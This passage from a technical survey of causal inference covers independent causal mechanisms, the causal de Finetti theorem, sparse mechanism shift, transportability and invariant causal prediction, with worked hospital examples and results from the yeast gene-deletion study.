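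Janzing and Schölkopf raise the more basic difficulty that it is unclear what the complexity of a real probability distribution is. A coin's true probability of heads may be a number that no program can print, which would make its complexity infinite, and it seems artificial to call one coin simpler than another because its probability is 1/π. They suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy, and admit that some unease remains. They also prove that the wrong direction can never need more than about twice the total description length of the right one, which limits how strongly description length can favor the right direction, even in theory. Practical tests use computable substitutes for K, and their results depend on the substitute chosen.

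### The causal de Finetti theorem

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, define independence of mechanisms statistically, by treating the mechanisms as random. They start from exchangeable sequences, whose joint probabilities stay the same when the sequence is reordered. For example, a hospital's patients are exchangeable if their order of arrival is irrelevant, which it would not be if the hospital switched drugs in June.

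Exchangeable cases need not be independent. In an unfamiliar hospital, finding that the first few patients were exposed makes it more likely that the next one was too. By Bruno de Finetti's classic theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no variables behaves as if someone had first drawn a probability θ at random and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that probability of heads.

Guo and colleagues extend this to a sequence of pairs (X1, Y1), (X2, Y2) and so on, where the subscripts now number the patients. For yes-or-no variables, they require two conditions:

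1. The sequence of pairs is infinitely exchangeable.
2. For every n, the values Y1, …, Yn are independent of the next patient's X, given X1, …, Xn.

If both hold, there are random parameters θ and ψ for which the joint probability of the first N pairs is

∫∫ ∏ p(yn | xn, ψ) p(xn | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

Here θ is the probability that X = 1, and ψ is the pair of probabilities that Y = 1 given X = 0 and given X = 1. Because μ and ν are separate distributions, θ and ψ are statistically independent. The theorem thus expresses the ICM principle as independence between the parameter for the cause, θ, and the parameter for the mechanism, ψ.

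The second condition can hold in the causal direction but fail in the reverse direction. Let X be exposure and Y illness. Suppose that 10% of patients are exposed in half of all hospitals and 90% in the other half, and that in every hospital the disease affects 80% of exposed patients and 20% of the rest. In a hospital of unknown type, if the first patient was exposed, the probability that the second was exposed is 82%, whether or not the first was ill. The condition therefore holds. It fails if X and Y swap roles. If the first patient was ill, the probability that the second is ill is 69% if the first was exposed but 31% if not, because exposure is a better clue than illness to the type of hospital.

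In this example ψ is the same everywhere, but the theorem would also hold if illness rates varied between hospitals as much as exposure does, provided that the two varied independently.

For more than two variables, the theorem gives one independent parameter, or set of parameters, for each mechanism in the graph. The condition becomes that each variable, given its parents' values, is independent of its other non-descendants in the same cases and of all its non-descendants in the next case. Guo and colleagues prove that under faithfulness this condition identifies the whole graph, whereas ordinary independent samples would identify only a class of equivalent graphs. Their results do not distinguish among structures that contain hidden confounders. Their proofs cover binary and categorical variables, and they expect the theorem to hold for continuous ones too.

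A single hospital, however large, has only one value of θ and one of ψ, so its data cannot show whether the two vary independently. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) makes this point about the theorem and explains that Guo and colleagues instead used data from many environments, each with its own draw of the parameters.

This definition therefore differs from algorithmic independence, which applies to the mechanisms of one environment. If both noise variances were 3.81947 in every hospital, they would be statistically independent, as constants always are, but they would still share information in Janzing and Schölkopf's sense.

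### Sparse mechanism shift

Neither definition limits how many mechanisms change between environments. For example, a system could have ten mechanisms, each with a 90% chance of changing in a new environment, independently of the others. This is consistent with the ICM principle, yet all ten would change in 35% of cases. If the chance were 10% instead, at most two would change in 93% of cases.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues add the hypothesis that real systems are more like the second case. Under this hypothesis, which they call sparse mechanism shift, small changes in distribution usually affect only some of the factors in the causal factorisation. They present it as consistent with the no-influence half of the principle, because if mechanisms did influence one another, a change in one would spread. But a lack of influence removes only one reason for many mechanisms to change together.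 Whether few of them change depends on the environments, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how small a change must be or how often it affects only some factors.

The hypothesis applies only to the causal factorisation. In the full running example, the number of factors that change depends on which of the three equivalent graphs one uses:

| What changes | X1 → Y → X2 (true) | X1 ← Y → X2 | X2 → Y → X1 |
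|---|---|---|---|
| s² (exposure) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Variance of N (disease) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| t² (machine) | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

If changes are sparse, the graph with the fewest changed mechanisms is a reasonable guess. A new machine alone would not distinguish the first two graphs, because it changes only p(X2 | Y), which is a mechanism in both. Distinguishing them requires a change in exposure or in the disease process. If all three quantities change at once, every factor changes in every graph, so counting changes does not help determine the causal direction.

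## What must be added to independent mechanisms to get a stable prediction

A warming climate changes the relation between altitude and temperature even though the mechanisms behind them are independent, so independent mechanisms alone do not guarantee a stable prediction. The argument from one to the other needs five premises:

1. The mechanisms are independent, so replacing one leaves the others as they were.
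2. Environments differ only by interventions.
3. No intervention replaces the mechanism of Y.
4. The data include the parents of Y, or an adequate substitute, and no hidden confounder connects them to Y.
5. The new inputs lie in a range that the training data cover.

The distribution of Y given its parents is therefore the same in the new environment, and a regression fitted to the old data can estimate it there.

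Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, state the middle of this argument as two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that joint distributions differ between environments only because some factors p(x_i | parents of x_i) have been replaced by others. Assumption 2 is that the factor for Y is the same in every environment or, equivalently, that Y is independent of the environment given Y's parents. Such a causal factorisation must exist, but it does not have to be known.

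Assumption 2 is the invariance assumption with the parents of Y as the set S, so anyone who accepts it can reach the conclusion without independent mechanisms. The ICM principle provides a reason to believe Assumption 2. If an analyst knows that nobody has intervened on the disease itself, the principle implies that a new machine or different patients will not have changed the disease's mechanism. This argument uses only the no-influence half of the principle. The no-information half helps with finding the graph.

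### What fails without each premise

Without independence, a change elsewhere can also change the mechanism that produces Y. For example, doctors might react to a more precise machine by starting treatment earlier. Exposure would then lead to milder disease, even though nobody set out to change the disease process.

If environments also differ in how patients enter the sample, the relation can change while every mechanism stays the same. For example, if a clinic admits only patients whose severity is above zero, patients with X1 = 0 have an average severity of 0.8 in the clinic, compared with 0 in the general population.

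Interventions on Y's own mechanism are probably the most obvious danger, and independence of mechanisms does not exclude them. It implies only that Y's mechanism won't change because another one did. Sparse mechanism shift doesn't exclude them either, because Y's mechanism may be one of the few that change. If it has an independent 10% chance of changing in each new environment, it has only a 12% chance of staying the same in all 20.

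So this premise has to come from knowledge of the case. Müller and colleagues give the example of predicting a car's gas consumption. Spending on gas is an effect of consumption, and that relation differs between countries because of taxes. It is much less plausible that the effect of road steepness or engine power on consumption differs between countries.

A hidden confounder can break the prediction even if nobody touches Y's mechanism. Suppose an unmeasured habit H, with variance 1, raises both exposure and severity, so that X1 = H + noise of variance s² and Y = X1 + H + N. High exposure is then partly a sign of the habit, and the slope of Y on X1 is

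1 + 1/(1 + s²).

The best coefficient on X1 is 1.5 when s² = 1 and 1.2 when s² = 4. In a hospital with s² = 4, the rule 1.5 X1 has an error of 2.25, while the best rule based on X1, 1.2 X1, has an error of 1.8. Müller and colleagues explain that when there is such a confounder and the environment affects X1, no method can make Y independent of the environment given X1.

An omitted cause of Y that is unrelated to exposure also makes the prediction unstable if its distribution differs between hospitals, for example if the cause is age and one hospital has older patients. If its distribution is the same everywhere, it is harmless and becomes part of N. For an analysis of birth rates in different countries, Müller and colleagues consider Assumption 2 reasonable if the model includes every variable through which the country affects the birth rate, such as GDP and education.

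Some methods that rely on independent mechanisms allow a limited kind of hidden confounding. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) assumes, separately from the ICM principle, that the environment completely explains the effect of any hidden confounder. Air pollution would qualify if it were the same for everyone in a city, and it would then not distort the slope of severity on exposure within that city. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the environment acts as a confounder if one ignores which environment each case came from. Assuming only that the environment explains any hidden confounding can be enough for learning the graph, but not for a stable prediction. If pollution makes the disease worse, patients with the same exposure will be sicker in a more polluted city.

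An invariant set can also include effects of Y, as in the example of the hospitals with identical machines. Müller and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, the most informative invariant set of relevant variables is exactly the parents of Y if the environment directly affects every child of Y. In the running example, this condition requires the machine to vary between hospitals.

Finally, an estimate of a mechanism can fail even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose severity rises with exposure up to a point and then levels off. A regression fitted to patients below that point will predict severity poorly in a hospital with much higher exposures, unless the analyst already knows the shape of the curve.

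Müller and colleagues ran simulations in which no intervention affected Y, using 1,365 settings with six variables. They trained networks on three environments and tested them on a fourth. With linear equations, a network that used only the true parents had a median test error of 1.06, compared with 1.79 for a network that used all the other variables. But the error of the network with the true parents had a long tail, with a 95th percentile 1.8 times the median with linear equations and 3.7 times the median when the size of the noise depended on the parents. One reason they suggest for such large errors is that the network may have to extrapolate beyond the training data.

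### Why neither assumption implies the other

Suppose the slope of Y on X1 is 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability in each hospital, s² varies independently of the slope, and every hospital has the same machine, with t² = 0.25. The mechanisms are independent by construction, but no set of predictors is invariant. The average slope is 1, and using X1 as the prediction of Y gives an error of 1 + 0.25 s², which is 1.25 when s² = 1 and 2 when s² = 4. Using the machine's reading X2 gives an error of 0.25 in every hospital, so here the effect of Y is a much safer predictor than its cause.

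*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) explicitly assumes this kind of independent variation in every mechanism, including the outcome's.

Invariance can hold without independent mechanisms. Suppose a government cuts its inspection budget, factories and laboratories both become less careful, and s² and t² both become four times as large. The budget cut changes the mechanisms for X1 and X2 together, so anyone who learns how much s² rose also learns how much t² rose, which violates the ICM principle. Yet given X1 = x1, Y is still normal with mean x1 and variance 1, so {X1} is an invariant set.

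If the policy also made the variance of N four times as large, {X1} would no longer be invariant. All variances and covariances would rise by the same factor, so every regression coefficient, causal or not, would stay the same. Comparing coefficients across environments would then not show which predictors are safe. Coordinated changes can therefore hide a system's structure even when its equations never change. Montagna mentions related work on gene perturbations, in which the causal functions stay fixed while the environment multiplies the noise variance.

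### In what sense independent mechanisms include invariance

Several authors describe independent causal mechanisms (ICM) and invariance as nearly the same idea. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues write that the ICM principle "entails" invariance, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that it "subsumes" invariance. Müller and colleagues use the name "ICM constraint" for the requirement that the relation between features and target be the same in all environments, but they need Assumption 2 to justify that requirement.

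Independence of mechanisms implies invariance in the sense that a mechanism stays the same when *other* mechanisms change. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues give the example of someone walking around an object. The viewpoint changes but the object and the lighting do not, which lets the viewer infer the object's three-dimensional shape. But someone could still turn off the lights, even though lighting is independent of viewpoint. Likewise, independence does not guarantee that Y's mechanism never changes, which is what a fixed predictor needs.

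Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, call the ICM principle and invariant causal prediction "related and similar notions". They then state the missing condition, which is that interventions do not affect the target's mechanism in either the training or the test environments. If this condition holds and the target's parents are observed and unconfounded, the two ideas support the same prediction. Even then, an invariant relation does not imply independent mechanisms, as the policy example shows.

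### A fixed predictor or quick relearning

If the invariance assumption holds for a known set of predictors, an analyst can fit a single rule and use it everywhere, without data from new environments or knowledge of the other mechanisms. If the assumption fails, it gives no way to repair the rule. Independent mechanisms allow an analyst who knows the graph to keep most of the model and relearn only the part that changed, but they do not guarantee that any rule will keep working.

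In a new hospital where only the slope of Y on X1 has changed, to an unknown value β, the best rule is 0.2 β X1 + 0.8 X2. Someone who knows that the machine and the noise in Y are the same as before needs to estimate only β. Doing so with ten labelled patients gives an expected error of 0.205, compared with the best possible error of 0.2. Fitting both weights on the same ten patients gives 0.257. Labels aren't necessary, because the slope of X2 on X1 is also β. Ten patients with known X1 and X2 but unknown severity would give about 0.206.

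Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, call fast adaptation "the complementary idea of invariance", because when most mechanisms stay the same, only a few have to adapt. They examine an earlier conjecture that the correct causal model always adapts fastest. In their main case, a cause and its effect each take one of K values, and an intervention changes either the cause or the effect.

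When the intervention is on the cause, the causal model has to relearn only K parameters, while the reversed model has to relearn K² + K. For K = 20, that is 20 parameters versus 420. The squared distance between the old and new parameters, which largely determines the speed of learning, is provably at least K times greater for the reversed model.

The conjecture fails when a hard intervention on the effect cuts its link to the cause. The causal model then has to relearn 400 parameters, nearly as many as the reversed model's 420, and in one set of simulations the reversed model learned faster. The causal model was still faster on average in those simulations, over equal numbers of interventions on cause and effect.

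A mechanism can also be reusable when no conditional distribution is invariant. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which X1, X2, X3 and Y are digits. In the old environment, Y is the last digit of X1 − X2 plus noise, and in the new one it is the last digit of X3 − X2 plus the same kind of noise. The distribution of Y given any set of predictors differs between the environments. But someone who knows Y's parents in both can learn noisy subtraction from the old data and apply it to X3 and X2 without any new data.

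Without that knowledge, they propose building a predictor for every possible choice of parents, with and without the old data, and choosing the one that predicts best on labelled cases from the new environment. This example has at most 98 candidates. If the mechanism of Y itself has changed in an unknown way, the old data do not help, and accuracy depends on the number of new cases.

They also tested a more complicated version of this search on computing greatest common divisors. The old data contained the operations needed, such as taking the larger of two numbers, but not the whole calculation. With about 20 new examples, the search did as well as a method that was given the true structure. A model trained only on new examples was still slightly worse after 1,000 examples. In other simulations, when the old data lacked an operation that the task needed, the search did no better than training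 on the new examples alone.

### What a known graph adds

Transportability theory, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed from 2011, determines whether a quantity in a new environment can be calculated from data collected elsewhere. It assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and which mechanisms each pair of environments shares. A selection diagram represents this knowledge by adding a node to the graph for each pair of environments, with arrows from that node to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two. If a set of predictors blocks every path from the added node to Y, the distribution of Y given those predictors is the same in both environments.

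But a quantity can be transportable without being invariant. Let hospital A have a slope of 1 and t² = 0.25, and let hospital B have a slope of 2, because its patients are more vulnerable, and t² = 4. A new hospital C has the same disease process as A and the same machine as B, and s² = 1 in all three. No set of predictors is invariant across A and B. But the graph implies that, in C, the distribution of Y given X1 and X2 is proportional to

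p_A(Y | X1) · p_B(X2 | Y).

Each factor comes from the hospital that shares it with C. The resulting rule is 0.8 X1 + 0.2 X2, the best possible in C.

| Rule | Error in C |
|---|---|
| Best rule for A | 2.60 |
| Best rule for B | 1.44 |
| Best rule for A and B pooled | 1.04 |
| X1 alone, with the slope from A | 1.00 |
| Disease process from A, machine from B | 0.80 |

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, extend this theory to representations, which are functions of the predictors such as sums or ratios. They give a procedure for deciding whether the average of a yes-or-no target Y, given a representation, is transportable. In a simulated example with four predictors, their method also combined factors from two environments. ERM did only slightly better than guessing, a regression on the best invariant representation did better than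 ERM, and the transported predictor clearly beat both with larger samples. They conclude that causal features are not necessarily better than non-causal ones.

They also show that the distribution of Y given a summary of the predictors can differ between environments even when the distribution of Y given all the predictors is the same everywhere. Suppose the summary is the number of risk factors a patient has, and one factor alone gives an 80% chance of disease while another alone gives 20%. Among patients with exactly one risk factor, the chance of disease can be anywhere between 20% and 80%, depending on what proportion have each factor.

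### What invariance recovers without the graph

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim then ask what remains possible when two assumptions replace the selection diagram. The first, stability of mechanisms, is that all environments share one causal graph and that any mechanism that is the same in all the training environments is also the same in the new one. The second, a form of faithfulness, is that an invariance in the training data always reflects the structure of the selection diagram rather than a coincidence.

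Their graphical-invariance duality theorem states that, under these assumptions, the average of Y given a representation can be calculated for the new environment if and only if it is the same in all the training environments.

The "only if" part holds because stability of mechanisms allows the new environment to be identical to any of the training environments. If the average differs between two training environments, it could take either value in the new environment. The "if" part uses both assumptions. Faithfulness implies that if an invariance holds in the training data, no changing mechanism can affect Y once the representation is known. Stability implies that no other mechanisms change in the new environment, so the invariance still holds there.

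Without a graph, searching for invariant relations is the best one can do under these assumptions, but it recovers less than the graph would. In the three-hospital example, stability of mechanisms would allow C to be identical to A or to B, so it cannot justify combining the two. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim make the same point about predicting India's economy from data on the United States and China. An expert may be sure that India is identical to neither, but the assumption of stable mechanisms cannot encode that knowledge.

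Stability of mechanisms is also a strong assumption about the future. If ten hospitals all use the same type of machine, the assumption implies that the eleventh does too, which was false in the earlier example.

The faithfulness assumption is easier to defend if the mechanisms are independent. In the earlier example where s² rose from 1 to 3 and t² from 0.25 to 0.5, the mean of Y given X2 stayed the same only because the two changes cancelled exactly. Such a cancellation has probability zero if s² and t² vary independently and continuously, but a policy that changes both together could produce it routinely.

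## Testing for invariance across environments

Someone who doesn't know the causal graph has to search the data for invariant sets of predictors. The standard method is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2015. ICP tests every set of predictors for invariance across the observed environments and returns the predictors common to all the sets that pass. It aims to find direct causes of the target while limiting the probability of including a variable that isn't one.

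### The procedure

In the linear version, the null hypothesis for a set S is that a single regression equation holds in every environment. There must be coefficients γ, equal to zero for all predictors outside S, such that

Y = γ·X + ε,

where ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. For a given S, only the least-squares coefficients can satisfy this, so there is no need to search over other values of γ. Peters and colleagues propose two tests, both of which check the slightly weaker hypothesis that the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in all environments.

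For each environment, the first test fits a regression to the data from all the others, predicts Y in the one left out, and compares the prediction errors with those expected from sampling noise alone. If the noise is Gaussian and the hypothesis is true, a scaled sum of the squared errors follows an F distribution. With k environments and a significance level of α, the test rejects S if any of the k p-values is below α/k.

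The second test is faster but approximate. It fits one regression to the pooled data and then compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances. It ignores the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

ICP applies one of these tests to all 2^p subsets of the p predictors, including the empty set, and returns the intersection of the subsets that the test does not reject.

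If the set S* of parents of Y is invariant, ICP returns a false cause with probability at most α. A valid test rejects S* with probability at most α. When the test does not reject S*, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*.

The procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, even with thousands of tests, because its guarantee depends only on the test for S*. The guarantee also doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables the interventions affected. By a similar argument, the union of the confidence intervals from all accepted sets covers the true causal coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

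But the guarantee covers only false causes, not missed ones. A procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it too.

### The procedure on the running example

Suppose one hospital has s² = 1 and t² = 0.25, and another has s² = 4 and t² = 1. With unlimited data, the regressions would give these results:

| Set | First hospital | Second hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | rejected |
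| {X1} | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | accepted |
| {X2} | slope 0.89, residual variance 0.22 | slope 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | rejected |
| {X1, X2} | slopes 0.2 and 0.8, residual variance 0.2 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | rejected |

The test rejects every set except {X1}, so ICP returns X1. The slope on X2 barely differs between the hospitals, and the main evidence against {X2} is that its residual variance almost quadruples.

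If the hospitals differ only in their machines, the empty set also passes the invariance test, so ICP returns no variables. This is reasonable, because the data are also compatible with a graph in which Y causes both X1 and X2.

If the environments differ only in exposure, {X1} and {X1, X2} pass the invariance test, and ICP returns X1. This answer is correct, but using both variables would give better predictions as long as the machines stay the same.

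ICP usually returns nothing when its assumptions fail. For example, when the unmeasured habit raises both exposure and severity, the slope of Y on X1 differs between the two hospitals, so with enough data the tests reject every set. Peters and colleagues also prove that a violation such as a hidden confounder can at worst lead ICP to return indirect causes of Y instead of direct ones, assuming faithfulness, unlimited data and a test that allows for nonlinear relations.

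They also describe a variant for hidden confounders, which requires only that Y − γ·X have the same distribution in every environment. It need not be independent of the predictors. In the example with the habit, only a coefficient of γ = 1 on X1 meets this requirement. This is the true causal effect, although neither hospital would use it for prediction. The variant is much harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer supplies the candidate coefficients.

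### Which environments reveal the causes

How many of Y's parents ICP finds depends on how the environments differ. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the parents, given enough data, if for each variable other than Y there is an environment in which an experimenter intervenes on that variable alone. Two environments are enough if one is undisturbed and the other changes the noise of each predictor by an independent random amount.

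ICP can find all the parents of Y from a single intervention on one variable. The intervention must be on the "youngest" parent, which does not directly or indirectly cause any other parent, and every other parent must directly cause it. These conditions are enough unless the coefficients happen to take exceptional values. In the running example X1 is the only parent, so a change in s² suffices. Intervening on an effect of Y can only rule that effect out, as the change of machine did for X2.

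ICP can fail at exceptional values even with a thorough set of experiments. Suppose Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A has mean zero and the same distribution as the noise in B. A's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B. Setting A to zero in one experiment and B to zero in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set is invariant and ICP identifies no causes of Y. Setting each variable to a value other than its mean would solve this problem.

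An analyst with only one dataset can create environments by splitting it on a variable that Y does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American pupils, comparing those who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college with those who lived further away. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only a pupil's test score (positive effect) and having a father without a college degree (negative effect) had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both effects are plausible, but no experiment is available to check them.

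### Simulations and the yeast study

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 linear Gaussian settings. ICP's rate of false selections stayed at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was the best method for finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise.

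Peters and colleagues ran their main test on real data with the full set of yeast measurements, which covers 6,170 genes. The 160 samples of ordinary yeast formed one environment, and 1,479 samples, each with a different gene deleted, formed the other. To keep the results they were predicting out of the data used to predict them, they divided the deletions into three blocks and predicted the effects of each deletion using only deletions from the other two blocks. They also left out any deletion of the target gene.

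They counted a prediction that gene A affects gene B as correct if deleting A had moved the activity of B into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. By this standard, 9.2% of random guesses would be correct. Testing every subset of the 6,170 genes is impossible, so for each target they first selected ten candidate genes by a regression method called boosting, and then tested sets of up to three. They discarded any target for which no set fitted well, and kept only results with a single cause.

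ICP made eight predictions that could be checked against the deletions, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand tries. Peters and colleagues also checked the eight highest-ranked pairs from each of four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlations. None of these methods had more than two correct.

The results varied with the settings:

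| Test | Preselection | Required fit | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (fast) | boosting | strict | 6 of 8 |
| Second (fast) | lasso | strict | 5 of 8 |
| Second (fast) | boosting | loose | 9 of 21 |
| Second (fast) | lasso | loose | 8 of 17 |
| First | boosting | strict | 3 of 4 |
| First | lasso | strict | 1 of 1 |
| First | boosting | loose | 6 of 7 |
| First | lasso | loose | 3 of 4 |

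(The lasso is another regression method that selects variables. "Strict" means that the best set for a target had to have a p-value above 0.1, and "loose" means above 0.01.)

Every version did far better than guessing, which is good evidence that invariance carries causal information in this system. But the error rate seems to be higher than intended. Peters and colleagues set the tests so that the chance of even one false cause among all the predictions would be 1%, and two of the eight were wrong by their criterion. They suggest nonlinear relations, hidden variables and side effects of the deletions as possible reasons, and note that a true effect may have missed the cutoff by chance. ICP was also very cautious, naming only eight of about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, although hundreds of thousands of those pairs met the criterion for an effect.

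### Nonlinear relations

A linear test can reject the true causes when the relations are curved, and the guarantee then fails. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which it also accepts a wrong set. Let the environment shift X1, and let

- Y = X1 + ½X1² + noise
- X2 = ½X1² − X1 + Y + noise

with both noise terms having the same variance. The best prediction of Y from X1 alone is a curve, so a straight line fits differently in different environments, and the linear test rejects {X1}. But the best prediction from both variables is exactly X1 + ½X2, because the squared terms cancel. {X1, X2} is the only set that passes, and ICP returns both variables, although X2 is an effect of Y. The coefficients have to match exactly for this to happen, so it should be rare.

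The natural solution is to test directly whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S, without assuming straight lines. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six ways of doing this. Some of them have obvious blind spots:

- One test checks whether knowing the environment improves the prediction of Y. It cannot detect a change that affects only the variance of the noise.
- Another fits one curve to the pooled data and compares the distributions of the residuals. Suppose Y = 2X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in an equally large one, where X and N have the same symmetric distributions in both. The pooled line has a slope of ½, and the residuals around it have the same distribution in both environments, so the test misses a complete reversal of the relation.

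Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that no useful test of conditional independence is valid without further assumptions. When X_S is continuous, practically no two patients have the same value, so a test has to compare patients with similar values and assume that the relation doesn't change too abruptly between them.

In simulations with samples of up to 5,000, all six tests kept false selections at about 5% or below, but they often missed true causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored each output by its overlap with the true set of causes, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The best scores were about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. The test that compares residuals was the most reliable overall, even though it cannot detect some violations of invariance.

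Heinze-Deml and colleagues also applied nonlinear ICP to fertility rates, using nine possible causes and treating continents as environments. Three sets of variables passed the invariance test. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic and social variables. No variable is in all three sets, so ICP returned nothing. But every set contains one of the two mortality rates, which are so highly correlated that either can stand in for the other. If the true set is among the three, at least one of the two rates must be a cause. They call such a group a defining set. The argument assumes that they measured every important cause of fertility, which they acknowledge is debatable.

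### When the data are too weak to reject a set

A set can pass the test because it is invariant or because there is too little data to show that it isn't. In the running example with s² = 1 in one hospital, s² = 4 in the other and the same type of machine in both, {X2} is not quite invariant. Its slope is 0.89 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other, and its residual variance is 0.22 and 0.24. With 100 patients per hospital, a 5% test for a difference in slopes would reject {X2} only about 39% of the time. When it doesn't, both {X1} and {X2} pass, and ICP returns the empty set because they have no variable in common.

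About 280 patients per hospital would raise the chance of rejecting {X2} to 80%. A test that compares only the variances of the residuals around a pooled line, as the fast test in effect does here, would need almost 10,000.

Low power is fairly harmless for finding causes, because it makes the output smaller but not false, but it is dangerous for prediction. Suppose t² is 0.25 in one hospital and 0.3 in the other. With 100 patients in each, a test will usually miss the difference and accept {X1, X2}. An analyst who then picks the accepted set that predicts best, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do, will rely heavily on X2, and the error will be about 2.5 on a new machine with t² = 4. ICP's guarantee does not cover this choice, because it applies only to the intersection of the accepted sets.

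Later work tries to learn more from the accepted sets than their intersection. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, give each predictor its own p-value, the largest p-value of any set that leaves it out. If this p-value is small, every plausible set includes the predictor. Selecting all predictors with p-values of at most α gives exactly the output of ICP, so relaxing the error rate in the usual way, with a milder correction for multiple testing, selects no more predictors than ICP does.

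One alternative limits the expected proportion of false causes in the output instead of the probability of any false cause. Another gives a lower bound on the number of true causes in any group of predictors. This second guarantee follows the same reasoning as defining sets. The true set is probably among the accepted ones, so if a group shares at least three variables with every accepted set, it probably contains at least three causes.

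In a simulated example with ten predictors, eight of them true causes, ICP returned only predictor 4 at the 20% significance level. The first alternative allowed a set of seven predictors, five of which were true causes. The second established with 80% confidence that at least three of predictors 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes, and exactly three were. Li and Goeman describe this example as relatively extreme. The second alternative requires no new assumptions and keeps everything ICP finds, so there is little reason not to use it.

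A Bayesian approach avoids the choice between accepting and rejecting a set. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give every set a prior probability and multiply it, for each patient, by the ratio

g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S),

where g is the distribution of Y given X_S estimated from all hospitals together and p_e is the one estimated from the patient's own hospital. For an invariant set the two are the same and the ratio is 1. For other sets the product shrinks as the number of patients grows.

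If the hospitals that differ only in exposure had 100 patients each, {X2} would have about a quarter of the weight of {X1}, ignoring sampling noise. If all sets were equally probable at first, the sets that contain X1 would have almost 90% of the total weight, whereas ICP would usually return nothing. With 500 patients per hospital, {X2} would have less than a thousandth of the weight of {X1}.

The data would still not favour either {X1} or {X1, X2}, because both are invariant, so any preference between them would come from the prior. Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the right set if only one set is invariant. The posterior probabilities also depend on the prior and on the assumed form of the distributions, and they do not limit false causes the way ICP does. Wu and colleagues mention a second Bayesian method, by Madaleno and colleagues (2025), which uses a hierarchical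 model to test whether mechanisms are invariant.

### The cost of searching

The number of predictor sets to test doubles with each added predictor. With 25 predictors there are about 34 million sets, and Wang and colleagues report that ICP and a similar method took more than half an hour. ICP can sometimes stop early, for example when it accepts the empty set or two sets with no predictors in common, but then its output is empty. To return any predictors, it generally has to test every set.

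One can reduce the number of predictors first, as in the yeast study, but this may discard a true cause. Bühlmann explains that selecting predictors by ordinary regression is valid under faithfulness, an assumption that ICP's guarantee does not otherwise need.

In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that in general no algorithm can avoid the search unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They consider linear regression with two environments and ask only whether any non-empty set of predictors has coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. They assume that the exact variances and covariances are known, so the difficulty does not come from sampling noise.

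Gu and colleagues' proof starts from a standard hard problem called 3SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to "true" or "false" so that a set of conditions all hold, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements holds". They show how to turn any such problem into a pair of covariance matrices that has an invariant set if and only if the conditions can all be satisfied. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

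The problem remains hard even when the data contain enough information to identify the right set, when unstable sets differ greatly between environments, and when the test compares whole distributions instead of coefficients. Gu and colleagues contrast this with choosing a small set of predictors for ordinary regression, where finding the exact optimum is also hard but the lasso is fast and usually predicts well. For invariance, they show that fast algorithms cannot produce even reasonably accurate estimates in the worst case.

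Real problems may be much easier than the worst case. When environments only add disturbances to the predictors, the computing time of a method by Wang and colleagues grows only polynomially with the number of predictors. Wu and colleagues replace the search over sets with an approximation that assigns each predictor its own probability. They ran it on the yeast data with all 6,169 possible predictors, without preselection, and report the highest accuracy of the methods they compared. Gu and colleagues, like many machine-learning researchers, replace the test with a penalty on instability. Such methods are faster, but Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a faster algorithm does not necessarily make the causes more identifiable.

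### Large samples and new environments

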